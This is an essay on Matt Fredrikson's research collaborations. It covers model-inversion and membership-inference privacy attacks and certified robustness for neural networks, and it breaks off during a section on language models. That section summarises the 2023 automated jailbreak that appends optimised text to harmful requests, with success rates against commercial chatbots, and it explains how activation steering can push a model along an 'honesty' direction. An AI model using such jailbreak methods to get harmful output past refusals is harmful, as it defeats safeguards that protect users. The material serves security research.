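# Matt Fredrikson's research collaborators, from machine-learning privacy to the security of language models

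## The people, and the early work with Somesh Jha on privacy

Matt Fredrikson is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh who studies the security and privacy of machine-learning systems. He studies how people can abuse a trained model, whether by extracting private facts about the people in its training data or by steering it into a wrong or harmful answer. He is also chief executive of Gray Swan, an AI security company that came out of the CMU group in 2024. His speaker biography for *Alignment and Control with Representation Engineering*, a University of Pennsylvania talk, lists him as an associate professor at CMU. He earned his doctorate at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. According to *Graduated Students and Postdocs*, the alumni list of Somesh Jha's research group there, he graduated in June 2015 and went straight to CMU as an assistant professor.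 Jha was probably his only adviser, since the list marks students whom Jha advised jointly with a colleague and Fredrikson's entry has no such mark.

Jha is a professor at Wisconsin with a doctorate from CMU. His research combines security with formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves mathematically what a program can and cannot do. Zico Kolter runs CMU's machine learning department, sits on OpenAI's board and is a founder of Gray Swan, according to the host's introduction in *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*. Andy Zou came to CMU from Berkeley for a doctorate under Kolter and Fredrikson. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit research organisation. The others are Fredrikson's doctoral students. Klas Leino designed neural networks whose predictions come with a proof that small changes to the input cannot alter them. Zifan Wang worked with Leino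 on those proofs and later on attacks against language models. Emily Black studied why models trained on the same data can make different predictions about the same person. Kai Hu extended these proof methods to larger networks.

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows, can do and wants, and judge a system's security against it. Fredrikson and Jha's early papers concern attackers with three aims. In model inversion, the attacker uses a trained model's outputs to infer sensitive attributes of a person, or a likeness of the model's training inputs. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a given record was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) describes using a second model for this, which learns how the target model's predictions on its training records differ from its predictions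 on other records. The third aim is to make a model give a wrong output by slightly changing its input, and the changed input is called an adversarial example.

### Running a dosing model backwards

Warfarin is a blood thinner that doctors prescribe to prevent strokes. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a clot and too much causes uncontrolled bleeding, and the right dose can differ tenfold from one patient to the next. Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, explain much of the difference, so medical researchers fit models that predict the dose from a patient's genotype, background and clinical history. They often keep the patient records confidential but publish the model. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) asked whether the published model reveals the confidential records.

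Security researchers and people who knew the medicine wrote the paper together. Eric Lantz was a doctoral student of David Page, a biostatistician at Wisconsin, and had already worked on warfarin dosing. Lantz (2016) thanks Jha for guidance through a "foray into privacy research" in *Machine Learning for Risk Prediction and Privacy in Electronic Health Records*, and devotes a chapter to the joint study. Simon Lin came from the Marshfield Clinic Research Foundation, and Thomas Ristenpart was then also at Wisconsin. Jha's side probably supplied the attack and Page's side the clinical modelling, though nobody has published a division of labour.

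Their data came from an international consortium that had collected records of warfarin patients at 21 sites in nine countries. The de-identified records were already public, and the team used them as a stand-in for the many similar datasets that are not public. They fitted a linear regression, which computes a weighted sum of a patient's attributes, to 2,644 patients and kept another 853 for validation.

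The attacker in their threat model can query the model and knows the target's stable warfarin dose. The attacker also knows how common each attribute value is in the data and how large the model's errors tend to be, both of which studies commonly publish, as well as either the patient's basic demographics (age, race, height, weight) or everything about the patient except the genes. This attacker is fairly well informed, since anyone who knows a stranger's stable dose has already seen part of a medical record.

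To infer the gene, the attacker writes out every candidate patient who agrees with the known facts, one for each combination of the unknown ones, and runs each candidate through the model. Candidates whose predicted dose lies close to the real dose get more weight, as do candidates whose attributes are common. For a possible genotype v, the score is

score(v) = Σ π(y, f(x)) · p₁(x₁) · p₂(x₂) · … · p_d(x_d)

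where the sum runs over the candidates x that have genotype v. Here f(x) is the model's predicted dose, y is the real one, and π(y, f(x)) is the probability of a true dose y when the model outputs f(x). For a linear regression, π is the height of a bell curve at the distance y − f(x). Each p is the frequency of one attribute value. The attacker picks the genotype with the highest score. Take a patient who needs an unusually low dose. VKORC1 comes in three combinations, G/G, A/G and A/A, and copies of the A variant lower the dose that a patient needs, so the A/A candidates land nearest the truth and usually win.

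Multiplying the frequencies treats the attributes as independent, the assumption that adds least to what the attacker knows. Fredrikson and colleagues show that, under this assumption, no other method has a lower error rate. They also point out that some models resist the attack altogether. A model that keeps only one bit of information about an attribute cannot reveal much more than that bit.

The attack predicted patients' VKORC1 genotype with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common genotype. A regression built to predict the genotype from the same data was only about 5 points more accurate. For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the purpose-built regression did better than always guessing the most common genotype, which three quarters of patients share. The team then ran the attack on the 853 patients who were not in the model's training data. For VKORC1,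 it was 3 points less accurate on them than on the training patients.

### What counts as a leak

That small gap is the basis of the most serious objection to the study. In *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, Francis and Wagner (2024) argue that the warfarin attack exposes no meaningful privacy leak. In their example, an attacker guesses "male" for every computer scientist in a data set and is right 80% of the time. Nobody has lost any anonymity, and the ratio of men to women in each job may be what the publisher wanted people to learn. They conclude that an attack has to beat the best inference the data allow about people who are not in the data set. The validation patients are not in it, and the attack is 3 points more accurate on the patients who are, a difference Francis and Wagner call negligible.

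Both sides accept the numbers but disagree about what to subtract from the attacker's accuracy. Fredrikson and colleagues reported the gap themselves and found over 100 rounds of cross-validation that chance did not explain it. Subtracting the 36% guess leaves 22 points, which measure how much better an attacker can guess a patient's genotype once the model is published. Subtracting the accuracy on outsiders instead leaves 3 points, which measure how much better the attacker's guess is because the patient was in the study.

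A standard teaching example supports the participation view. In the slides of SoS-VO's *Differential Privacy and Data Analysis*, an insurer knows that Alice smokes, reads a study linking smoking to lung cancer, and raises her premium. The study has hurt Alice, but it would have hurt her just as much if she had never taken part, and the link between smoking and cancer is the kind of thing research is meant to find. But a patient whose genotype an insurer has guessed may not care how the insurer guessed it. The argument is also harder to apply in genetics, because Francis and Wagner's principle covers outsiders who are independent of the people in the data, and relatives are not independent of them. Lin raised this point in the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *Researchers Search for New Ways to Balance Big Data and Privacy*, asking whether someone who publishes their own genetic data should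 first get a sibling's consent.

Even as a measure of what publishing the model reveals, 22 points is too high. VKORC1 variants differ in frequency between populations, so an attacker who knows a patient's race can beat the 36% guess without a dosing model. The warfarin data support Francis and Wagner's view of the training patients as a group, but an average of 3 points could still include a few unusual patients who lost much more.

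### The price of differential privacy

The second half of the warfarin study tested a defence. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what an algorithm releases. An algorithm K satisfies it at level ε if, for any two data sets D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one row, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S].

A smaller ε gives a stronger privacy guarantee. At ε = 1 the two probabilities can differ by a factor of about 2.7, at ε = 5 by a factor of about 148, and at ε = 20 by a factor of nearly 500 million, which makes the guarantee meaningless in practice. The team tried two published methods. One adds noise to the function that the regression minimises, and the other releases a noisy synthetic copy of the data, to which anyone can fit an ordinary regression.

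With the noisy regression at ε = 1 or below, the attack did no better on training patients than on outsiders, and at ε = 1 it beat the VKORC1 guess by only 5 points. By ε = 5 it again did better on training patients, and near ε = 20 it worked almost as well as with no protection. The synthetic data leaked more than the noisy regression at every level of ε.

To see how the noise would affect patients, the team simulated a clinical trial. Each simulated patient took warfarin for 90 days, starting from the standard fixed dose of 10 mg a day, a dose set by the ordinary genetic model, or a dose set by a private one. A physiological model computed how the patient's blood responded, and the dose was adjusted at simulated clinic visits. The team then used published rates to convert the clotting measurements into risks of stroke, bleeding and death. At ε of 5 or less, private dosing raised the risk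 of death or other harm to as much as 1.26 times the risk under the fixed dose. Private dosing improved on the fixed dose only at ε of 20 and above. Because the fixed dose uses no genetic data and so leaks none, a clinic that insisted on strong privacy would have done better to use the fixed dose than the private model.

The baseline dispute changes how one should read this. At ε = 1 the attack's lead over guessing fell from 22 points to 5, and at most about 3 of those 17 lost points were specific to the training patients. The rest disappeared because the noise blurred the general relation between gene and dose, which good dosing depends on. Fredrikson and colleagues acknowledge that differential privacy is not meant to protect attributes. The harm to simulated patients is a real result about those two methods, but much of it came from obscuring how the gene relates to warfarin dose in general.

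The paper still won a best-paper award at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2014, and a Test of Time award there ten years later. SoS-VO's *CyLab Researchers Win Two 'Test of Time' Awards at USENIX 2024* attributes the later award to the paper's role in opening up the study of privacy in pharmacogenetics.

### Faces from a name

The warfarin model outputs a single number, the dose. Many classifiers also output a confidence value for each possible answer, and in 2015 Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart introduced attacks that use those values in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*. By then Fredrikson had moved to CMU and Ristenpart to Cornell Tech. The three researchers used decision trees built on a lifestyle survey to estimate whether a respondent had admitted to cheating on a partner. They also recovered recognisable pictures of people from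 a face-recognition model, using only a person's name and access to the model.

In the face attack, the attacker starts with a featureless image, checks how confident the model is that it shows the named person, and works out which small pixel changes would raise that confidence. After many rounds, the image gets closer to what the model associates most strongly with the name. If the model's training pictures for that name all show one person, the result can look like that person.

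Fredrikson and colleagues found that rounding the confidence values thwarts this sort of attack with almost no loss of usefulness. They also tried a privacy-aware version of a standard algorithm for growing decision trees. Rounding works because the search relies on detecting tiny rises in confidence, which an ordinary user doesn't need to see. The warfarin team had no such easy defence, because the attacker and the doctor wanted the same information.

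Francis and Wagner's objection applies much less to the attack on faces. A person outside the training data has no label in the model, so the attack could not have worked equally well on them. The weakness of the 2015 result is its narrow scope. According to Jia, in *The Secret Revealer*, inversion had until then succeeded only on simple models such as linear and logistic regression, and attempts on even simple neural networks had produced nothing convincing. Jia and co-authors then made the idea work on deep networks, with a high success rate, by using a generative model to keep the search among plausible images.

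### Defining the leak

After two demonstrations of model inversion, Fredrikson and Jha still had no general definition of it, and their next papers on privacy tried to supply one. Xi Wu, whom the University of Wisconsin–Madison lists as a joint student of Jha and Jeff Naughton, led the first attempt. In *A Methodology for Formalizing Model-Inversion Attacks*, Wu, Fredrikson, Jha and Naughton (2016) recast inversion as a game of the kind cryptographers use, in which an attacker with access to the model tries to guess a hidden attribute. For models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, they tied the attacker's success to the attribute's influence, meaning how often flipping that attribute flips the output. If flipping it never changes the output, the attacker cannot infer the attribute from the output. They also found that some models are easy to invert, but that inversion quickly fails when a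 little noise is added.

Yeom, Fredrikson and Jha (2017) took up the question of participation, and Irene Giacomelli joined them for the version published in 2018. In their setup, a coin flip decides whether the attacker is given a record from the training data or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker's advantage is the success rate on training records minus the success rate on fresh ones. For membership inference, success means answering "member", and for attribute inference it means naming the hidden attribute correctly. Fredrikson and Jha, two of the warfarin authors, had therefore already adopted the subtraction that Francis and Wagner called for six years later.

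The definition leads to a short proof that overfitting, a model's tendency to do better on its training data than on new data, is enough to give membership away. Suppose the model's error on a record, ℓ, never exceeds some maximum B. The attacker measures ℓ and answers "member" with probability 1 − ℓ/B. On training records this happens with average probability 1 − R_train/B, where R_train is the average training error, and on fresh records with average probability 1 − R_fresh/B. The advantage is the difference,

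(R_fresh − R_train) / B,

which is the amount of overfitting divided by a constant. For attribute inference, overfitting has to combine with the attribute's influence. Overfitting is not necessary, however. Yeom and colleagues construct a training procedure that hides membership information in a model that generalises well. The warfarin result fits this picture, since a linear regression with a modest number of attributes and 2,644 patients has little room to overfit, and the attack gained little on its training patients.

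They also proved that differential privacy caps the membership advantage at e^ε − 1. At ε = 0.25 the cap is about 0.28. At ε = 1 it is 1.72, which adds no constraint because the advantage can never exceed 1. The theorem therefore does not guarantee what the warfarin team saw, which was the training gap vanishing at ε = 1.

An attack's advantage score can still be a misleading measure of its practical danger. Francis and Wagner give the example of an attack that identifies every member and wrongly flags 5% of non-members. About 95% of the people it flags are members if half the people tested are members, but only about 17% are if members make up 1% of those tested. The advantage is 0.95 in both cases. They find that virtually all papers on membership attacks make the mistake of assuming an unrealistic share of members.

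Attribute inference did even worse when other researchers tested it. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) compares several attacks, including one of Yeom's, with imputation, which fills in the missing value from known correlations without using the model. The targets were gender and race in census records, and gender and ethnicity in a Texas data set. In three of these four settings, three of the attacks did worse than both imputation and always guessing the most common value. The later evidence mostly favours the sceptics about attacks like the warfarin one, in which the adversary sees only a model's outputs and wants one missing fact. Membership inference held up better, and Leino later extended it to attackers who can inspect a model's internals.

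### From what models reveal to how they fail

In 2016 Jha and Fredrikson also co-wrote a paper on a different kind of attack. Its lead author was Nicolas Papernot, then a doctoral student of Patrick McDaniel at Pennsylvania State University. Jha may have been the link, because he and McDaniel had advised a researcher together, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel, Jha, Fredrikson, Celik and Swami, 2016) first classifies attackers by what they want and what they know about the network. The researchers then measured how little of an image an attacker must change to make a network that reads handwritten digits output a digit of the attacker's choosing. Changing a few per cent of the pixels nearly always worked, while people still read the original digit.

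In a June 2026 interview, Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, the host brought up a ten-year-old paper on adversarial settings, almost certainly this one. Fredrikson said that the work of Ian Goodfellow, an early researcher on adversarial examples, had directly inspired it. But its technique also resembles the one in the face paper. In both, the attacker computes how a model's output responds to each pixel and then changes the pixels that help most. The face attacker does this to produce an image of somebody's face, while the digit attacker does it to make the model give a wrong answer.

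That difference let the pair avoid the argument that had followed the warfarin study. Showing that a model leaks private information requires deciding what an attacker could have guessed without the model, and reasonable people disagree about that. But anyone would agree that a network has failed if it classifies a plain 3 as an 8. This kind of failure doesn't depend on private training data, so the problem affects every classifier that someone has a reason to fool.

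## The doctoral students and networks with provable guarantees

Fredrikson's doctoral students at CMU continued both lines of work, on what models reveal and on how they fail. Klas Leino published on both, starting with membership inference. Anupam Datta and Fredrikson both advised Zifan Wang. Wang's publication list, *Research Publications*, includes the 2023 thesis *On the Feature Alignment of Deep Vision Models*, which studies how a vision model's explainability relates to its robustness. By 2023, Wang was at CAIS and Datta was at the company Truera. Kai Hu was still publishing from CMU with Fredrikson in 2026.

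### Traces of memorised data

In *Stolen Memories*, Leino and Fredrikson (2019) gave the membership attacker a copy of the network. Yeom's attacker saw only the size of the model's errors, so it could learn nothing from a network that did as well on new data as on its training data. Leino and Fredrikson suspected that such a network might still reach its answers differently on the two kinds of data. They trained a network to recognise faces, using photographs that included one of Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, against a distinctive pink background. The network relied on the background in that photograph, but mostly on Blair's face in new ones.

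The attack looks for features like that background, which predict the label in the training data but not in general. In another of their examples, sunglasses appear in 10% of celebrities' photographs overall but happen to appear in 30% of one celebrity's training pictures. The network may learn to treat sunglasses as a sign of that person. An attacker who can see this inside the network has some evidence that a picture of the person in sunglasses was in the training set. The attack combines many such clues into a probability of membership. It requires no training records, only other data from the same population.

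Leino and Fredrikson argued that confidently identifying even one person is a privacy violation. They therefore focused mainly on precision, the share of flagged records that really were in the training data, and showed that an attacker could raise it by acting only on the most confident inferences. Precision is a better measure of danger than the advantage score, but their tests still drew half the records from the training set, an unrealistic share that Francis and Wagner later criticized. They also found that differential privacy at ε = 16, a level used in practice, could leave the attack nearly as accurate as on an unprotected network.

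### How a certificate works

Defences against adversarial examples had a poor record by then. Researchers would train a network to withstand the known attacks, and somebody would find a stronger attack that broke it. Certified robustness is meant to end this cycle by proving that changing an input by less than a stated amount cannot alter the prediction, whatever method the attacker uses. There is no known fast way to decide this exactly for a deep network, so Leino and Fredrikson instead used a check that takes little computation. It may fail to certify a safe prediction but, in theory, never certifies an unsafe one.

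Take a classifier with two possible answers. The network computes one number, f(x), and answers "cat" if it is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Its Lipschitz constant K bounds how far that number can move for each unit of change in the input:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between two images, each treated as a long list of pixel values. To change the answer, an attacker has to move the output from f(x) to zero, a distance of |f(x)|. Since each unit of change in the input moves the output by at most K, the prediction at x is safe within the radius

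|f(x)| / K.

If the output is 0.9 and K = 1, the radius is 0.9. When there are more than two answers, the same calculation applies to the gap between the highest score and each of the other scores, and the smallest radius is used.

Finding K is the hard part. A deep network is a chain of layers, and multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on K. Ten layers each bounded by 1.2 give a bound of about 6.2, which shrinks the radius for the same output of 0.9 to about 0.15. The true safe radius may be much larger, because the product is exact only if the change that each layer stretches most comes out in the direction that the next layer stretches most. A loose bound therefore loses most of the radius that could be guaranteed, and much of the group's later work went into tightening it.

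### Building the bound into training

Ordinary training pays no attention to K. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, a normally trained network had a Lipschitz constant above ten million, which makes any certified radius negligible. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, built the bound into training by giving the network one extra output, meaning "not certified". If j is the winning class and ε the radius to be certified, the score of the extra output is

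max over i ≠ j of [ fᵢ(x) + ε · Kᵢⱼ ]

where Kᵢⱼ bounds how fast the gap between the scores of classes i and j can change. This is the most that any rival could gain on the winner if an attacker moved the image by ε in the worst direction. Suppose "cat" scores 3.0, "dog" scores 1.0 and ε is 0.14. If K is 10, the extra output scores 2.4, so "cat" wins and is certified. If K is 20, it scores 3.8 and the network answers "not certified".

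No training image has "not certified" as its correct label. The usual training procedure therefore penalises the network for wrong answers and for right answers it cannot certify, which pushes K down. On CIFAR-10 the bound fell to 15.8.

These networks use a single constant for every input. Earlier work had suggested that good results needed a separate, tighter constant around each image, which takes a lot of computation. Leino and colleagues proved that if separate constants can certify a set of points for one network, another network can certify the same points with a single constant. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find that network.

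They tested at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14 on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. Certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 58.4%, compared with 51.3% for the best earlier method with an absolute guarantee. Accuracy under a standard attack was 69.2%, so the share of images the network classifies correctly and robustly at this radius is between 58.4% and 69.2%. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 77.0%, compared with 85.7% for the same architecture with normal training, for which no images could be certified.

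One of the methods it outperformed, which scored 50.9%, came from Kolter's group at CMU, where his student Eric Wong also worked on provable defences. Wong's thesis, *Provable, structured, and efficient methods for robustness of deep networks* (2020), lists Kolter as committee chair and Fredrikson as a member. So the two professors were examining the same research at least three years before their joint work on language models.

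### From ImageNet to two billion parameters

CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels across, while ImageNet, the standard large benchmark, has full-sized photographs in a thousand classes. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), by Hu, Andy Zou, Wang, Leino and Fredrikson, was the first paper to achieve absolute guarantees on ImageNet. Zou and Wang were therefore already working with Fredrikson on proofs before the three of them began attacking language models.

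Larger tasks need deeper networks, which usually consist of residual blocks. Each block outputs the sum of its input x and a correction g(x). If g has Lipschitz constant K, the usual bound for the block is 1 + K. That bound is exact only when the correction points in the same direction as the input, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. If the correction is as long as the input and perpendicular to it, the sum is 1.41 times as long as the input, while the bound allows for 2. Over ten such blocks, the length grows by a factor of 32, while the bound allows for 1,024.

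Hu and colleagues made the correction linear, so the input plus the correction is a single linear operation whose constant can be estimated closely. The non-linear steps that a network needs go between the blocks. On CIFAR-10, going from 6 blocks to 18 raised certified robust accuracy from 65.5% to 66.6%. An ordinary residual network stayed at about 60%, and a plain network without residual connections failed to train at 18 blocks.

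They also changed the training objective, because the old one separated the correct class from only its closest rival. During early training on a 200-class version of ImageNet, the closest rival changed from one pass through the data to the next for more than 30% of the images, so each pass partly undid the last. The new objective separates the correct class from all its rivals. On the full ImageNet, the network reached 45.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 35.0% certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255. Checking all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute.

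The same paper reports an obstacle to applying the method directly to language models. Transformers, the networks behind these models, depend on an operation called self-attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. The team tried modified versions that do have one, but those certified fewer images than the simpler design.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) scaled the approach up to between one and two billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Kai Hu, Haoqi Hu and Fredrikson built the network from operations that never lengthen a change to the input, so K is at most 1 however many layers there are. The network relies mainly on orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length.

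Keeping a matrix orthogonal during training is difficult because the usual update adds a small correction, and the result is no longer orthogonal. LipNeXt instead multiplies the matrix by a small rotation. Computing that rotation exactly is slow, but when the update A is small, I + A + A²/2 is close enough, where I is the identity matrix. The errors build up, so once per pass through the data the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

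A vision network also has to combine information from neighbouring parts of the picture, usually by convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted sum of the values around it. The three researchers proved that a convolution acting on one channel at a time, with the picture's edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if exactly one weight is non-zero and that weight is 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the picture and, if the weight is −1, flips its signs. LipNeXt's shift module therefore moves a sixteenth of the channels one step in each of four directions and leaves the rest in place. Without the shifts, certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 73.2% to 53.6%.

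| ImageNet model | Parameters | Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu, Zou and colleagues' 2023 design | 51 million | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet, with synthetic training images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Hu, Zou and colleagues' 2023 design | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
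| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt's clearest gain is at radius 1. At radius 36/255, it leads BRONet, a rival design from another group, by half a percentage point but has more than twenty times as many parameters. However, BRONet was trained on extra synthetic images, and without them it reached only 37.6%.

### Randomized smoothing

Kolter had taken a different approach in 2019, when he, Jeremy Cohen and Elan Rosenfeld published a form of randomized smoothing that works with any network architecture and needs no Lipschitz constant for the network. The program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and returns the answer the network gives most often. A slightly altered image produces almost the same collection of noisy copies, so if one answer wins by a wide enough margin, no small change to the image can overturn it.

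The program estimates the margin from a sample of the noisy copies, so an unlucky sample can lead it to certify an unsafe prediction. Researchers usually set the chance of that at 0.1%, which requires about 100,000 runs of the network for each certificate. In Leino's tests on CIFAR-10, smoothing took more than ten hours to certify the test images, while the globally robust network took 0.4 seconds.

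Smoothing certified more images on CIFAR-10, though, 64.2% against 58.4%, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it also scored higher on ImageNet. They argue that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates can be unacceptable in security and finance. That worry is reasonable when an attacker can try many times, but a Lipschitz certificate is only as reliable as the program that computes it. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports two bugs in the code that Leino's team released and a third weakness caused by rounding in computer arithmetic. One bug could make the program compute far too small a Lipschitz constant, and the researchers exploited it to produce adversarial examples for 8,682 test images that the program had certified as safe. They warn that someone could publish a model that passes the check but is much less robust than it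 appears. These flaws don't affect the theorem, but a user who relied on the code could have been worse off than one who accepted smoothing's known error rate.

### Whether small guarantees are worth having

A more basic objection is that all these guarantees cover only tiny changes. A radius of 36/255 lets an attacker change one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 brightness steps. If the attacker changes all of the roughly 150,000 values in an ImageNet picture equally, each can change by less than a tenth of a step. Real attackers don't keep to such limits. Researchers have fooled face recognition with specially made glasses and used stickers to make sign-reading systems mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

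Mangal, Leino and colleagues, including Wang, Hu, Datta and Fredrikson, took up the objection in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023). The ℓp in the title stands for a family of distance measures that includes straight-line distance. The researchers present resistance to tiny changes as a minimum requirement. Nobody can write down a formula for "looks the same to a person", and a proof would need one. Using a second network to judge similarity does not help, because an attacker could fool both networks at once. Researchers can still handle some larger changes mathematically. A rotation alters nearly every pixel, but a single angle describes it, and they can bound that angle.

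This is a convincing case for a minimum standard, but that standard offers no protection against the eyeglasses. The gap between the standard and actual attacks is even wider for text. Mangal and colleagues' examples include an attack that Zou, Wang, Kolter and Fredrikson had published with others a few months earlier, which makes a chatbot comply with a request by adding a string of gibberish to it. They concede that such strings do not fit directly into a small ball around the original input.

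The other complaint is that certified networks are less accurate. Mangal and colleagues reply that they need not be. If images with different correct labels are always at least 2ε apart, as they appear to be in standard data sets, then some function classifies all of them correctly and is robust at radius ε. Leino had also proved that one such function has a Lipschitz constant tight enough to certify every point exactly. That function may be hard to find, however, and Leino's analysis indicates that it requires a larger network than robustness alone would.

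LipNeXt partly supports this argument. It improved on both the accuracy and the certified robust accuracy of the 2023 network on ImageNet. But the gap between the two measures grew from about 11 points to 16, and training for radius 1 instead of 36/255 lowered ordinary accuracy by another 16 points. So far, guarantees have reduced accuracy in practice, even if in theory they need not. Mangal and colleagues also admit that the practical impact of this research "remains unclear" and that few people deploy certified defences.

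### Decisions that turn on a stranger's record

Emily Black and Fredrikson studied a different kind of irrelevant change. In 2021 they introduced leave-one-out unfairness, which, according to *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (2022), concerns how stable a model is when one training record is added or removed. A loan applicant might be refused, for example, because a stranger's record was in the training data. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) measured how often predictions change in this way by comparing 24 networks whose training data differed by one record. On a German credit data set, 26% of the test applicants got different predictions from at least two of the networks. On six other data sets the figure was between 3% and 6%, including 3% on the warfarin records that Fredrikson had used in 2014. Changing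 only the networks' random starting values had a larger effect on most of the data sets, and gave 57% of the German applicants conflicting predictions. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, points out that this randomness makes it hard to tell what effect removing one person's record had.

Their remedy, the selective ensemble, trains several networks from different random starts and has them vote. It answers only if the leading answer's margin passes a statistical test, and otherwise abstains. Kolter's smoothing uses the same test, but with noisy copies instead of retrained networks. At the usual 5% threshold, five networks always abstain because even a unanimous vote fails the test, while ten can answer if at least nine agree. With ten or more networks, Black and colleagues found no conflicting answers on any data set. Ensembles of twenty abstained on less than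 4% of cases in six of the data sets, but on 16.5% of the German applicants. The ensemble and the globally robust network are both designed to abstain when they cannot rule out that a prediction depends on something irrelevant, such as faint noise in a picture or a stranger's record. Neither method guarantees that an answer is correct, and the ensemble was wrong about roughly one in five of the German applicants it classified.

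## Language-model attacks and defences with Zou, Kolter and Hendrycks

While his students were extending certificates to ImageNet, Fredrikson began working on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with such a request anyway.

Andy Zou probably brought the new group together. His advisers at Berkeley were Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt, according to *Andy Zou*, a profile by the AI safety training programme MATS. Hendrycks also published with both professors. Gray Swan's *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field* lists at least four papers that Hendrycks and Zou wrote together between January 2021 and June 2022. One introduced MMLU, which became a standard test of a language model's general knowledge.

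Zou, Wang, Kolter, Fredrikson, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr wrote the group's best-known paper, the July 2023 attack on chatbots. Carlini and Nasr were then at Google DeepMind. Zou listed both CMU and CAIS as affiliations, and Wang listed only CAIS. CAIS, Hendrycks's organisation, also supplied computing power, but Hendrycks is not an author and is not credited in the acknowledgements.

That changed three months later with the paper on representation engineering, where Hendrycks is the last author, a place that usually goes to the senior researcher in machine learning. Eleven of the paper's 21 authors listed CAIS and only three (Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson) listed CMU, which suggests that the project was based mainly at CAIS. Hendrycks is also last on the circuit-breaker paper of 2024. According to its footnotes, Kolter's role was advisory, and Zou and Fredrikson did the work while at Gray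 Swan. Zou is the first author on all three papers, though author order is weak evidence of who had which idea.

### The attack of July 2023

People had been jailbreaking chatbots by hand, usually by inventing a scenario that misled the model. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated this in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program found text that, when added to a harmful request, made open models comply. The same text also worked on commercial models whose internals the researchers could not access.

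They reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. In the detailed results, the attack succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 but 46.9% of those to GPT-4. The 2.1% applies to Claude 2, while the attack succeeded 47.9% of the time on an older Claude model. These figures count a request as a success if any of several texts worked. Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models they used, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers and so resembled it. They informed OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing.

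The method drew little on Fredrikson's earlier research. Zou and colleagues trace their search technique to AutoPrompt, a 2020 language-processing method, and describe their changes to it as minor. They cite the 2016 paper on misread digits only as general background.

They also cite three defences against adversarial examples, including two from their own earlier work: Kolter's randomized smoothing and the globally robust networks that Leino developed with Fredrikson. They write that such defences are "almost never used in practice" because they take too much computation, make models less accurate and usually stop only a narrow kind of attack.

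The threat model also changed. Certificates cover only slight changes to an image, because a large enough change turns a picture of a cat into a picture of something else. Zou and colleagues point out that a chatbot should not produce harmful content however the prompt is worded, so they could let the attacker add any text. This makes failures easier to recognise.

### Reading and steering internal states

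The group next studied what happens inside a model. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens, and for each token every layer of the network computes a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) studied the whole list together, whereas many researchers try to explain the numbers neuron by neuron. They took this approach from a debate in cognitive neuroscience, and used it to look for directions in the space of activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty or harmfulness.

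The researchers find a direction for honesty by giving the model the same material twice, once with a prompt to be honest and once with a prompt to be dishonest. They record the model's activations each time and subtract one set from the other. Since the two versions are otherwise almost identical, the difference should mostly reflect honesty. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough. The differences vary from one example to the next, so the researchers use principal component analysis to find the direction along which they vary most. They call this direction the reading vector, v.

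To read a new activation R, they multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in v and add the products. The sum, written R·v, is the reading, and a higher reading means that the activation lies further along the direction. If R and v had only two numbers each instead of thousands, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and R = (2, 1), the reading would be 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0.

Steering changes R while the model is running. The simplest way is to add or subtract the vector:

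R′ = R ± v

In the example, adding v gives (2.6, 1.8) and raises the reading to 3.0. Another operation removes the concept altogether by subtracting the part of R that lies along v:

R′ = R − (R·v / ‖v‖²) v

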